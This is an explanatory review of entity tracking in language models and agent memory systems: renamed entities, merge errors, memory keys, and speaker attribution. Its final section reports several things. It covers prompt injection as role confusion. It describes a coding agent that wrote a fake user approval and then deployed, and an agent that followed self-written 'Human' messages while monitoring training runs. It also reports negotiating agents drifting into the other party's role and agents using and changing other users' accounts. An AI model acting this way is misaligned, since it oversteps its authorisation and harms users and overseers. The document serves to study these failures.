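If a Python program swaps the names `len` and `print`, `len("kayak")` displays the word and `print("kayak")` returns 5. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) found that language models wrote incorrect code after such swaps. Some became more confident in the wrong answer as they grew larger, although larger models usually do better. The models still treated each name as if it had its usual meaning. This is a merge error, because the models assign a function's history to the different function that now has its name.

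The Python test shows how strongly models can rely on a name's familiar meaning even after being told explicitly that it has changed. It does not show how they would handle Norvale, a name they have never seen. The models tested date from 2023.

### Changing a name throughout the text

Several newer experiments replace a name throughout the text. They show how much a model relies on the name itself, but they don't require the model to connect an old name with a new one.

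*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models can recognise hostility behind polite language. The researchers renamed the characters in 170 scenes but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. They excluded questions whose answers depended on the original names, leaving 508. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for the base model and three larger ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, with the largest drop in Qwen3.8-Max. A model the researchers had trained for the task kept its accuracy. All the models answered without extended reasoning.

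*CineSubBench* (2026) made a similar change to film subtitles and asked five models to write about the story. All five scored lower when the central characters had new names. The decline was statistically clear for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not for the other three.

The original names must have helped these models. A model may have recognised a character from its training data, or inferred gender or culture from the name. *CineSubBench* notes that replacing a name changes all of these cues at once, so the result cannot show which one mattered. Made-up names for ordinary objects may have done so little harm in the tidying stories because the models had no prior knowledge of a particular ring in Nora's drawer, whereas they could already know a lot about a famous character.

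*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on conversations and on versions of them altered in seven ways. One alteration swaps the things that the speakers mention, so a question about oranges and a reply about watermelons become a question about watermelons and a reply about oranges. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for the original conversation and every altered version. On the conversations that the researchers altered by hand, none of the ten models in the main comparison scored above 49%.

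The other scores suggest that small changes of wording had little effect on the models. GPT-3.5 answered 71.4% of the questions correctly for the original conversations and 70.9% for the altered ones. Its strict score was only 42.9% because it had to get about five versions right in a row. If its errors had been independent, the strict score would have been even lower, at about 0.71⁵ = 18%. Its main problem was making many mistakes on both sets. The other models in this comparison had at most 16 billion parameters.

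### Forgetting a fact or failing to connect two names

If a model can't give the amount Kestrel owes, it may have failed to find a fact from 37 pages earlier, and the change of name may not be the cause.

Length alone can cause such failures. *Needle Threading* (2024) tested whether models could find the value stored under a given key in a very long list. The key's name never changed, yet most models became less accurate as the list grew, especially when the key was near the middle. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, scored perfectly at every length.

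*Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) also found that accuracy fell in longer texts, but the location of the facts made little difference. Accuracy showed no clear trend when the first relevant document was moved from near the start of a 10,000-token text to near the end. One explanation the paper considers is that models write shorter reasoning when the text is longer, and so miss some of the information they need.

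Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model's internal workings. They put increasing amounts of filler between the statements the model had to remember, up to 10,000 tokens in total. Retrieval by wording became weaker and retrieval by position became less precise, particularly for statements in the first half of the text. Long texts may therefore be harder even when every name stays the same, and a name change adds another step to retrieval that is already less reliable.

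Three questions about the company would help separate the two problems. A tester should ask each in a fresh conversation, since the third could reveal the connection.

- How much does the company formerly called Norvale owe?
- How much does Kestrel owe?
- Are Norvale and Kestrel the same company?

| Debt, asked with old name | Debt, asked with new name | Same company? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
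| wrong | wrong | yes | The model cannot find the debt. |
| right | wrong | no | The model has split the company in two. |
| right | wrong | yes | The model can make the connection but does not use it, as in a reset. |

The tester should also ask about the debt in a version of the report that is the same length but never changes the name. If the model does equally badly on that version, the renaming is not the cause.

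The third question resembles a test in *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which asks whether two names from the history of the Mongol world refer to the same person. Its main test set has 158 pairs that do and 158 that do not, including identical names that belong to different people, so a model that always answered "same" would score 50%. The test checks only whether a model connects the names, not whether it then uses the connection to retrieve a fact.

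Vashistha and colleagues provide a little evidence that connecting expressions that refer to the same thing is not always the main difficulty. They examined 200 of GPT-3.5's answers and noted whether each question required working out what a word such as "he" or "it" referred to. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 66% of the questions that did (47 of 71) and 56% of those that did not (72 of 129). The two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, but many mistakes clearly had nothing to do with linking a pronoun to a name.

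Answers about long stories can also be hard to score. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) asks questions about novels whose right answers change as the plot develops. It uses multiple-choice questions because a model could express the same answer in many valid ways. Aliases cause the same problem. If a character has three names and the answer key lists only one, a grader that compares words could mark a correct answer wrong and wrongly record that the model treated one character as two.

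## How agent memory decides whether a new mention is a known entity

An AI assistant that works with someone for months can't attend to all their past conversations, so developers give it a memory. This program stores facts from each conversation and adds a few of them to the language model's prompt when they seem relevant. If the program files a fact under the wrong person or company, the model may never see it.

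A memory program, like an object tracker, has to match new observations to existing records. The tracker can use an object's position and motion, but the memory program usually has only a name and the words around it.

### A fact's path through memory

Suppose a user writes, "Alex moved our standup to 10:45." The memory already holds a time of 9:30 for the standup with Alex Chen. A system with all the usual parts handles the message in five steps:

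1. **Extraction.** A language model turns the message into a self-contained fact, such as "The user's standup with Alex is at 10:45", and lists the entities in it. It also has to work out what words such as "she" and "our" refer to.
2. **Entity resolution.** The program decides whether this Alex is Alex Chen, another Alex on record or somebody new.
3. **Choice of a key.** The program files the new time under a key for one changeable property of one entity, here Alex Chen's standup time.
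4. **Supersession.** If the key already has a value, the program marks that value as no longer current. The old time, 9:30, remains in the history.
5. **Retrieval.** When the user later starts a message about the standup, the program searches its facts and puts the best matches in the prompt.

An error in an early step affects the later ones. If the program opens a new record for Alex in step 2, the key in step 3 will also be new, so the program won't retire 9:30. The prompt may then contain both times. Some systems skip steps 3 and 4 and leave the model to choose between old and new values.

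### How Hindsight scores a match

Hindsight is a memory system from the company Vectorize. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe its general method, which compares a new mention with known entities by spelling, by the other entities mentioned alongside them, and by time. Vectorize's *Entity Resolution in Agent Memory* (2026) gives the weights:

score = 0.5 × name similarity + 0.3 × shared neighbours + 0.2 × recency

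Each part runs from 0 to 1. If the best score is above 0.6, the program adds the fact to that entity's record. Otherwise it creates a new entity.

Name similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both names. "Sarah" and "Sarah Chen" score 2 × 5 ÷ 15 = 0.667. The shared-neighbours score measures how much the other entities in the new fact overlap with those that have appeared alongside the known entity. The recency score is higher for entities seen in the past seven days.

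The table applies the formula to four cases, under the assumptions that the neighbours overlap by half in each case and that recency falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the seven days. The two Zephyrons are different companies, and Kestrel is the new name of Norvale, the company from the earlier example.

| New mention | Known entity | Last seen | Name | Neighbours | Recency | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
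| Sarah | Sarah Chen | 2 days ago | 0.333 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.626 | correct match |
| Sarah | Sarah Chen | 2 weeks ago | 0.333 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.483 | split |
| Zephyron Cloud Systems | Zephyron Cloud Solutions | 2 days ago | 0.391 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.684 | merge error |
| Kestrel | Norvale | 2 days ago | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.436 | split |

The two companies' names are more alike than the two names for Sarah, so raising the threshold to 0.65 would reject the correct match and still accept the wrong one. The wrong match is most likely when the user first mentions Zephyron Cloud Systems, because the program has no record with exactly that name to match instead.

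Kestrel would not even reach the scoring stage. To save time, Hindsight first searches for known names that share three-letter sequences with the new one, and "Kestrel" and "Norvale" share none.

Vectorize argues that a memory system can distinguish people with the same name by the other entities mentioned alongside them. In its example, the memory holds an engineer called Alex, who appears alongside "React" and "Sprint 14", and a customer called Alex, who appears alongside "Acme" and "the renewal". The system links a new fact about Alex and the Acme renewal to the customer because that Alex has already appeared with both.

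The example starts with separate records for the two Alexes, but the formula makes it hard for the second record to be created. An identical name contributes 0.5 to the score, so any Alex seen in the past three and a half days passes the threshold on name and recency alone. If the user first mentions the customer the day after talking about the engineer, the score is at least 0.67, and the system adds the customer's facts to the engineer's record.

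According to Vectorize's *Entities*, the same name in a completely different context may get a separate record. However, Hindsight's database allows only one entity per name in each memory bank, so two people named Alex could have separate records in the same bank only under different names, such as "Alex" and "Alex from Acme".

Hindsight has no table of aliases, and it can't merge two records later or split one that mixes two people. Vectorize defends this as the cautious choice, since bulk merges and splits can do a lot of damage and a duplicate record does less harm than a corrupted one. Retrieval can make up for some duplicates. If the user once said "Norvale is now called Kestrel", that fact mentions both companies, so a search that follows links between entities can get from Kestrel to Norvale's debt.

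Developers who know in advance which people will come up can avoid the formula by giving Hindsight a fixed list of them. The extraction model must then assign each mention to a name on the list, so "Sarah", "Sarah Chen" and "she" can all lead to one record. This method depends on the model assigning mentions correctly, and it doesn't suit an assistant whose users keep mentioning new people.

### Aliases, links and reviews

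*H-Mem* uses a sequence of rules instead of one score. The program first looks for an exact name with a compatible type, then compares the new name with all known names and aliases, using shared words and approximate spelling. If it finds a match, it adds the new fact to that entity and can save the new name as an alias. If not, it creates a new entity.

Saved aliases only help with names the program has already connected, so they don't help with the first mention of Kestrel, which resembles nothing on record. The exact-name rule would also make the program merge two different people called Alex, whatever the context, because they have the same name and type.

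When a short name or nickname remains a separate entity, H-Mem can add an "overlap" link between it and the entity it may refer to. This is a useful compromise for "Sarah" and "Sarah Chen", since a search can follow the link to find both sets of facts, but the facts stay separate if the names belong to different people.

Another compromise is to merge automatically only when the match is strong. Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication* describes a system with two thresholds. The system merges the mention into the known entity if the match scores above the higher threshold. If the score falls between the two, it creates a separate entity and records the possible match as pending. The score can't rise above the lower threshold when spelling is the only evidence and one name contains the other.

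### What keys do for facts that change

After the program finds the right person, it still has to replace outdated facts. Deng and Sinchaisri studied this step with a memory program that gives every fact a start time *a* and an end time *b*. A fact is current at time *t* if *a* ≤ *t* < *b*. When a new value arrives under the same key at time *u*, the program sets the old value's end time and the new value's start time to *u*. Each key therefore has at most one current value, though that value may be wrong.

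The test used five generated sets of messages, each with 160 facts about people or projects. Some facts never changed and others changed up to four times. Each set also had about 1,000 unrelated messages. The 1,200 test queries were unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". For each query, the program could add up to six facts to the prompt.

Deng and Sinchaisri examined the prompts as well as the final answers. A model can pick the right time from a prompt that also contains the wrong one, so a correct answer doesn't rule out a memory error. They called a prompt clean if it contained the current value, no outdated value and no value belonging to someone else with the same name.

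With correct keys, none of the 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. When the program ignored the keys, 70.3% did, usually alongside the current value. The share of clean prompts was 87.7% with keys and 24.7% without.

The test exaggerates how often facts change, since 80% of them were revised at least once. Deng and Sinchaisri recalculated the results for a memory in which 70% of facts never change. Without keys, the share of clean prompts rose to 60.3%, still far below the 87.7% with keys.

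Switching to semantic search, which matches text by meaning, did not solve the problem because it also found old values: "the standup is at 9:30" is about as close in meaning to the query as "the standup is at 10:45". When every method was limited to current facts and given the identities of the people in the conversation, a simple keyword search performed within two percentage points of the program's own ranking.

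Deng and Sinchaisri then gave some new values a fresh key (a missed merge) or another fact's key (a false merge).

| Error rate | Missed merges: prompts with an outdated value | False merges: queries whose current value is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 59.2% | not tested |

Outdated values appeared more often than the error rate might suggest, probably because a fact that changes several times gives the program several chances to miss a change. A false merge can retire an unrelated fact, and it also leaves an outdated value in place because the misfiled value doesn't replace the one it should have. When false merges occurred at a 20% rate, 19.3% of prompts also contained an outdated value.

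Correct keys can still fail if they are too broad. When the program used one key for a person's standup and sync meetings, it retrieved the current meeting time in only half of cases. An old value could also replace a newer one when messages arrived out of order. With out-of-order messages for 30% of the facts, the share of clean prompts fell from 87.7% to 74.7%. Ordering the values by the time stated in each message fixed the problem.

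### Why better key recall gave worse prompts

Deng and Sinchaisri compared four language models with a simple rule for assigning keys, after having a language model reword most of the messages. The rule assigned a key only if it recognised a known entity, a word for the property and a suitable value.

| Key assigner | Correct key | No key | Wrong property | Clean prompts | Current value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
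| Simple rule | 1,023 | 245 | 0 | 78.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,173 | 7 | 88 | 59.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1,164 | 11 | 93 | 56.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,250 | 5 | 13 | 64.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,205 | 25 | 38 | 59.3% | 30.7% |

The models always chose the right person or project, but they sometimes confused its properties. For three of the four models, the most common mistake was filing a room under the key for a meeting time. For example, a message might say that the standup with Alex has moved to room 16C. If the model files this under the standup's time, the room replaces the stored time of 10:45, and the memory no longer has a current time for the meeting.

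Missing a key does less damage because the old and new values both stay available, so the model that writes the answer may still choose correctly. It cannot do so when the current value is missing from the prompt. In a test of 240 queries without keys, 154 prompts contained an outdated value, but Qwen2 7B repeated one in only 45 completions.

Deng and Sinchaisri conclude that avoiding wrong keys matters more here than finding every revision. This fits the direction of the results, but the published counts don't explain the whole difference. Qwen2.5 7B misfiled only 13 messages. Even if each error removed one current value and the test asked about each of those values twice, only 26 of the 720 queries would be affected, or under 4%. The current value was missing for 27.5% of queries with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 4.7% under the rule, so something else must have removed values too.

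The rule also came with a list of the entities and the six kinds of property in the test, an advantage it would not have in ordinary use.

### Keys in ordinary conversation

Deng and Sinchaisri removed this advantage in a test where language models had to invent a key for each message and reuse it when the same property came up again. They took 32 questions from LongMemEval, a public memory test with 500 questions about simulated chats between users and assistants. Each of the 32 concerns a fact that the user states and later updates, and both values appear word for word in the chat.

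The models rarely gave both messages in an update the same key. Qwen2 7B never did so, and it used 1,025 different keys for 1,198 messages. Showing it similar existing keys raised the number of correctly linked updates to two out of 32, a merge recall of 0.062, and no method did better. But it also raised the share of keys that covered messages from unrelated questions, from 4.2% to 29.4%.

Depending on the method, 59% to 72% of prompts still contained an outdated value. Favouring recent messages without using keys produced clean prompts for 25% of questions, compared with 16% when the program did nothing to handle updates. With only 32 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Both language models in this test had about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger models.

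Other systems score much higher on LongMemEval. *H-Mem*, for example, reports 91% accuracy on the benchmark's update questions. These results are compatible with the lower ones because the usual score counts only the final answer. A capable model can receive both the old and new values, compare their dates and answer correctly even if the memory never connected them, so a high score doesn't show that the memory recognised an update.

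Removing H-Mem's network of entities also had a limited effect on LoCoMo, another public test, which is built from ten long conversations. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.9%, so most of the test's questions can be answered without the network.

### Facts about the wrong person

In the main experiment, correct keys removed outdated values but left 145 prompts containing a fact about the wrong person. All 145 came from the 223 queries in which a first name could refer to more than one person. In 94 of these prompts, the right fact ranked first, but the program then filled the remaining space with facts about the wrong person.

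One remedy is to let the program use only facts about the person the user is writing to. This removed every wrong-person error, but the program then found only 2% of the facts it needed when the user mentioned someone else. In a message to Priya about Alex, for example, it would miss almost everything its memory held about Alex.

Deng and Sinchaisri also tried estimating who the name refers to. Each candidate gets 1 point for being in the conversation, up to 1 point for past associations with the people in it, and up to 0.25 for recency. The program converts the points *s* into probabilities:

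P(candidate) = e^(*s* ÷ 0.5) ÷ the sum of this term over all candidates

If the user is writing to Alex Chen and everything else is equal, Chen scores one point higher than Alex Rivera, which makes the odds e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, in Chen's favor. If the user is writing to Priya, and half of her recorded associations are with Rivera and none are with Chen, Rivera scores half a point higher and the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in Rivera's favor. The program keeps facts about the more likely person and drops those about the other.

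This reduced wrong-person errors from 12.1% to 3.2% of prompts and still found 98.5% of the facts about people outside the conversation. It works only if the memory already has two separate people to choose between.

Three of LoCoMo's ten conversations have a speaker called John, and the program stored all three Johns as "john". When Deng and Sinchaisri put the conversations into one memory and asked about speakers who shared a first name, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from the conversation of another speaker with the same name. The estimate could not help because the memory had only one record for "john".

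### Deciding when the user asks

A memory program can also postpone the decision about which entities are the same. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that never merges entities with similar names. It keeps Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with revenue of $5.1 billion, and Zephyron Cloud Systems, with revenue of $18 million, as separate records joined by a "similar name" link. The system also keeps old values, with the dates when they applied.

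DISCERN still measures how similar two names are when it stores a fact. The score is 0.6 times the share of words the names have in common plus 0.4 times the similarity of their numerical representations. The two Zephyron names share two of their four distinct words, which adds 0.3 to the score. A high score makes DISCERN link the two names, whereas in Hindsight it would put one company's facts into the other's record.

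When a question arrives, a language model searches the records for up to eight rounds. What it finds determines the response.

| What the search finds | Response | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more possible entities | Ask which one the user means | What is Zephyron's revenue? |
| No matching entity, or no current value | Decline to answer | Who founded Zephyron Cloud Systems? |
| One entity whose value has changed | Give the latest value and mention the earlier one | What is Zephyron Cloud Solutions' revenue? |
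| One entity with a single value | Answer | What is Zephyron Cloud Systems' revenue? |

With this method, a mistake affects one answer and leaves the records intact. If DISCERN creates an extra "Zephyron Cloud" record from a hurried message, a later search can find it through the links and ignore it. But linking depends on similar names, so the method doesn't particularly help with Norvale and Kestrel.

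Ahuja and colleagues tested DISCERN on ENT-310, a set of 310 questions about invented companies and sales conversations. The memory contained answers to 210 of them. The table compares DISCERN with the three strongest of eight competing systems. "Extract and retrieve" stores facts and summaries and uses one model call to identify the entity a question is about. "Repeated search" lets a model search the original conversations several times. HippoRAG2 searches a network of entities. The last column, calculated from the published scores, weights every question equally.

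| System | Stable facts (84 questions) | Changed facts (40) | Keeping similar entities' facts apart (71) | Ambiguous entities (15) | Average of the four categories | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 92.9% | 90.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Extract and retrieve | 97.6% | 97.5% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Repeated search | 94.0% | 97.5% | 90.1% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 89.0% |
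| HippoRAG2 | 96.4% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 33.3% | 76.9% | 86.7% |

DISCERN scored 0.800 on ambiguous entities, and the best rival scored 0.400. There were only 15 questions, so DISCERN gave 12 correct responses and the rival gave six. Responses that ask the user for clarification can also earn credit, and asking for clarification is one of DISCERN's four built-in responses.

Two rival systems did better when every question counted equally. Ahuja and colleagues instead gave each category equal weight, because nearly every system handled stable and changed facts well and those questions would otherwise dominate the average. This is reasonable for comparing abilities, but it gives a category of 15 questions as much influence as one of 84.

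DISCERN scored below both of these rivals on the questions about keeping similar entities' facts apart, which are the closest test of merge errors. "Repeated search" works directly from the original conversations, so it also avoids merging records when it stores information. Ahuja and colleagues did not include Zep, their main example of a system that merges entities at that stage, among the eight rivals. The results therefore don't directly compare early and late decisions.

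The cause of DISCERN's higher score on ambiguous entities is also unclear. In separate single runs, removing the tool that looks up similar names left this score unchanged at 93.3%, while removing the tool that checks dates lowered it to 66.7%, although dates should have little to do with ambiguous names. That drop is four answers out of 15 and may be noise.

There is stronger evidence that DISCERN can detect when its memory lacks an answer. Another 100 questions were about properties missing from its memory, or about companies that resembled known ones but had never come up. DISCERN declined to answer or asked for clarification on 91% of them, and wrongly declined 2.9% of the answerable questions. For HippoRAG2, the figures were 73% and 4.3%. Repeated search declined 62% of the unanswerable questions, but wrongly declined only 1.4% of the answerable ones.

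Searching at question time is slow. DISCERN averaged 7.6 seconds and 5.7 lookups per question, and 8.5 lookups for ambiguous entities. Hindsight applies its formula when the fact arrives, so the user does not have to wait for it later.

Late decisions also need good records. Deng and Sinchaisri gave Qwen2 7B a list of dated facts and asked it to select the current ones for each query. The share of prompts with an outdated value fell from 80.0% to 38.1%, but the model also discarded many current values, so the share with the current one fell from 99.8% to 45.4%. DISCERN avoids part of this task by recording which value replaced which when it stores them. It must therefore recognise updates early, even though it postpones decisions about identity.

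DISCERN also came first on LoCoMo, averaging 66.3% across four categories, against 63.8% for HippoRAG2. LoCoMo does not test confusion between similar entities, so this shows only that the system can answer other kinds of question. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Mem0, a widely used memory system, averaged 13.9% in this test, but its overall accuracy was 61% to 66% in the *H-Mem* experiments, which used different language models and scoring.

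### Finding the step that failed

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the memory failed to store a fact, lost a detail or failed to retrieve what it had stored. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that separate these errors and applies them to four systems, including Mem0 and StructMem, which stores information as a network.

In one test, the system stores an essay about one person and then gets a question about another. For example, the essay might include the fact that Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish, and the question might be whether Noah Brooks eats it. The correct answer is that the assistant has no information about Noah. All four systems did fairly well, but when the program retrieved more facts for each question, some answers began with a statement that the model did not remember the person and then used someone else's habits to answer anyway. Adding more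 facts to a prompt can cause wrong-person errors even when the records are correct.

Another test checks whether a system can keep several facts that are true at the same time. A user might wear a fedora to look smart, a beanie in the cold and a bucket hat in the sun. A program that allows only one value for "preferred hat" could mark the first two as outdated, much as a broad key confused the standup with the sync meeting. In practice, the systems mostly stored the preferences but failed to retrieve all of them. StructMem did especially badly, although it was good at following chains of cause and effect. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern.

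A stronger language model inside the memory system did not generally help and sometimes made the results worse, partly because stronger models could write wordier memories. Storing every conversation in full avoided losing details but made it harder to find all the relevant facts, a problem for any system that keeps everything and decides later.

Garg and colleagues found few storage errors outside Mem0, but their definition of a storage error would miss many merge errors. They count a fact as stored if any trace of it appears in the memory, even under the wrong person. A system could file Yuki's allergy under Noah and still pass, so testers also need to check which record holds the fact.

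## How assistants lose track of who is speaking

A memory program can file a fact under the right person and still lose track of who stated it. This matters because an assistant should act on "delete the old files" if its user wrote it, but not if it came from a web page or the assistant's own earlier reply.

A language model receives all of this as one stream of text. The program around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the stream and puts a *role marker* before each message. The usual roles are *system* for the developer's instructions, *user* for the person, *assistant* for the model's own replies, and *tool* for search results and other software output. During training, the model has to learn to connect each statement to the marker before it. The common formats have only one "user" role, so if several people write to the same assistant, the marker alone doesn't show which of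 them wrote a message.

### Whether models register the markers

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 open models distinguish their own messages from others. The same text was placed in a conversation as the model's own message, as a user's message and as a system message, so that only the role marker differed. In 13 models, the activations for the model's own message were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 also answered correctly when asked who had written the message. The other 12 models showed neither distinct activations nor correct answers. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the seven, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

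The internal difference works much like the binding IDs that tie facts to entities. Li and colleagues edited this difference in six models so that the model's own message resembled a user's. The models then stopped identifying the message as their own, but they still answered at least 93% of questions about its content correctly. A model can therefore lose track of who wrote a message while retaining its content.

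In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by the marker that labels the speaker. As a result, text that imitates a trusted speaker can gain that speaker's authority.

### Taking its own words for the user's

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's programming agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that Dwyer had written that message.

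On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs on its own, sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human" and then followed it. Some of these messages changed how it monitored the runs. Another user in the same discussion had seen Claude Code approve its own request to save changes to a project.

It is unclear whether the harness or the model is at fault. In a follow-up in *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) suspected that the harness was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. But readers reported similar mistakes with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation was near the model's length limit. A language model can also predict what a user would say next, so it may write the user's side of a conversation if it loses track of whose turn it is. The raw stream would help settle the matter by showing which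 speaker marker came before "Please deploy". A user marker would have given the model reason to believe the user wrote it, while an assistant marker would mean the model misattributed its own words.

Assistants can make the same mistake with a tool's output. *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation*, a complaint on the feedback forum of the search company Kagi, describes an assistant that searched the web and then insisted in later replies that the user was showing it the results.

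Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of error in six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The user supplied both words in half of a set of word pairs, and the model came up with the second word in the other half. When asked immediately who had supplied the second word, every model correctly identified all of its own words.

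When the question came only after the whole list, the models correctly identified the source of about 76% of the user's words but only 38% of the words they had made up themselves, crediting the user with the other 62%. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%. The average was already 57% without feedback, so the feedback reduced the bias towards the user but did not make the models better overall at telling the sources apart.

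### Drifting into a partner's role

When two agents negotiate, each has a role and private instructions. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that take on their partner's role instead of their own. In one conversation, an agent booking a room for a customer began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The customer's instructions were still in the agent's prompt, so the failure resembles a reset.

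The main experiment had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and business supplies. It combined 22 versions of the customer agent with three of the seller and ran each combination at least ten times. GPT-4o then read the conversations and judged whether either agent had abandoned its role. Its judgements matched people's in 91% of a sample of 150.

Role drift rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and type of deal. GPT-4o drifted in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted in 64% to 73% of conversations in every setting, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Extended reasoning made little difference. Models that used it averaged 32.8%, and those that did not averaged 37.7%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

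Drift began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted about 9.6 turns. Drift may become more likely as a conversation gets longer, but something about the last stage of a negotiation, when the two sides are settling on terms, could also cause it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only the conversations that ended in a deal, which were 93% of the total. Every conversation in which they found drift would therefore have passed a test that checked only for a deal.

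Telling an agent that it represented only the customer's interests did not eliminate the problem. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly. The most effective remedy was requiring agents to state their role in a separate field of each reply, which reduced drift to 9%. This test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so the figure excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had drifted most.

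### Carrying one user's conventions over to another

Some organisations give a whole team one assistant with a shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant stores this explanation and later applies it to a colleague who means the calendar year. The colleague gets a wrong answer, with no sign that it used someone else's definition.

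To measure the problem, the researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but would cause errors for another. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent, based on GPT-4o, could complete without that convention in its memory. They also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote each interaction before it was stored to remove anything specific to one user.

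| What the shared memory held | Later tasks affected | Affected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chat (Slack) | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital database queries (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital database queries (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |

The researchers chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, so these rates measure how readily the agent carries a convention over rather than how often it does so in a real office.

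Rewriting worked well for chat, where the convention existed only as text, but the hospital assistant also stored the program code it had written for earlier questions. If one user had asked for rounded costs, the rewriting removed the request but left the rounding command in the code, which the assistant then reused for someone else. On eICU, almost all the resulting failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user would notice.

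Assistants can confuse users even when each fact is labelled with its source. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the shared memory labelled each preference with the user it belonged to, and the instructions gave priority to the current user's preferences. Agents still sometimes applied another user's preferences, such as how to serve a drink or which class to fly.

### Two people on one account

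Most assistants identify a person by an account, but accounts and people do not always match. If someone uses one account at work and another at home, the assistant treats them as two people, so an allergy mentioned through one account won't be on record under the other. When a family shares an account, the assistant treats all of them as one user.

Both errors can affect permissions. Suppose Dana and Omar run a shop and share an assistant account, and Dana also has a private account.

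1. On Monday, Dana uses the shop account to tell the assistant that it may pay bills under $500 from her card without asking. It stores the note "The user lets me pay bills under $500 from their card without asking."
2. On Wednesday, Dana changes her mind and withdraws the permission through her private account. The assistant stores the withdrawal there.
3. On Friday, Omar uses the shop account to request payment of a $420 bill for a new sign. The assistant finds Monday's note and pays from Dana's card.

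The assistant has treated Dana and Omar as the same person by applying her permission to his request. It has also treated Dana as two people, because it didn't apply her withdrawal to the record of her permission.

Fixing only one error would not be enough. If the assistant linked Dana's two accounts but still treated everyone on the shop account as one user, it would ask before paying, but on Friday it would ask Omar, who could approve a payment from Dana's card. If it distinguished Dana from Omar but did not link her accounts, it would not apply her permission to him, but it would still pay her own bills without asking.

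A voice assistant in the shop would have to tell its users apart by their voices. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a test, *M3-SLU*, of more than 12,000 items from recorded conversations and found that models can understand what people said but often fail to identify who said it. According to *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), when the words offer a clue to who is speaking, leading speech models rely on their meaning and ignore the voice. Such a model might attribute a remark about Dana's card to Dana even when someone else made it.

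For written group chats, *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) proposes keeping the original messages with their speakers' names, alongside separate records for each person and for the group. Each derived record links to its source, so the system can check the record against what someone wrote.

### Naming the owner of each record

Attributing account access to the wrong person is especially risky. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a shared memory from 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved from memory included another user's login, but agents rarely used it. One model used another user's login in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

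Misuse became common when the user's own login was missing and the memory listed someone else's login as the user's. In that case, seven models each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. The next table shows how the wording of the memory note affected two of these models.

| How the note presented the login | DeepSeek Flash: runs with misuse, out of 35 | Claude Sonnet 5: runs with misuse, out of 35 |
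|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Record with the owner's name at the start | 4 | 3 |
| Sentence about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 |
| The same sentence with the owner's name | 0 | 1 |
| Record that wrongly names the current user as owner | 32 | 30 |

Across all the paired tests, adding the owner's name to the sentence reduced misuse from 92 runs to one, out of 305. But when the memory contained only the user's own logins, agents given sentences naming the owner completed three to five fewer tasks per model than agents with no memory.

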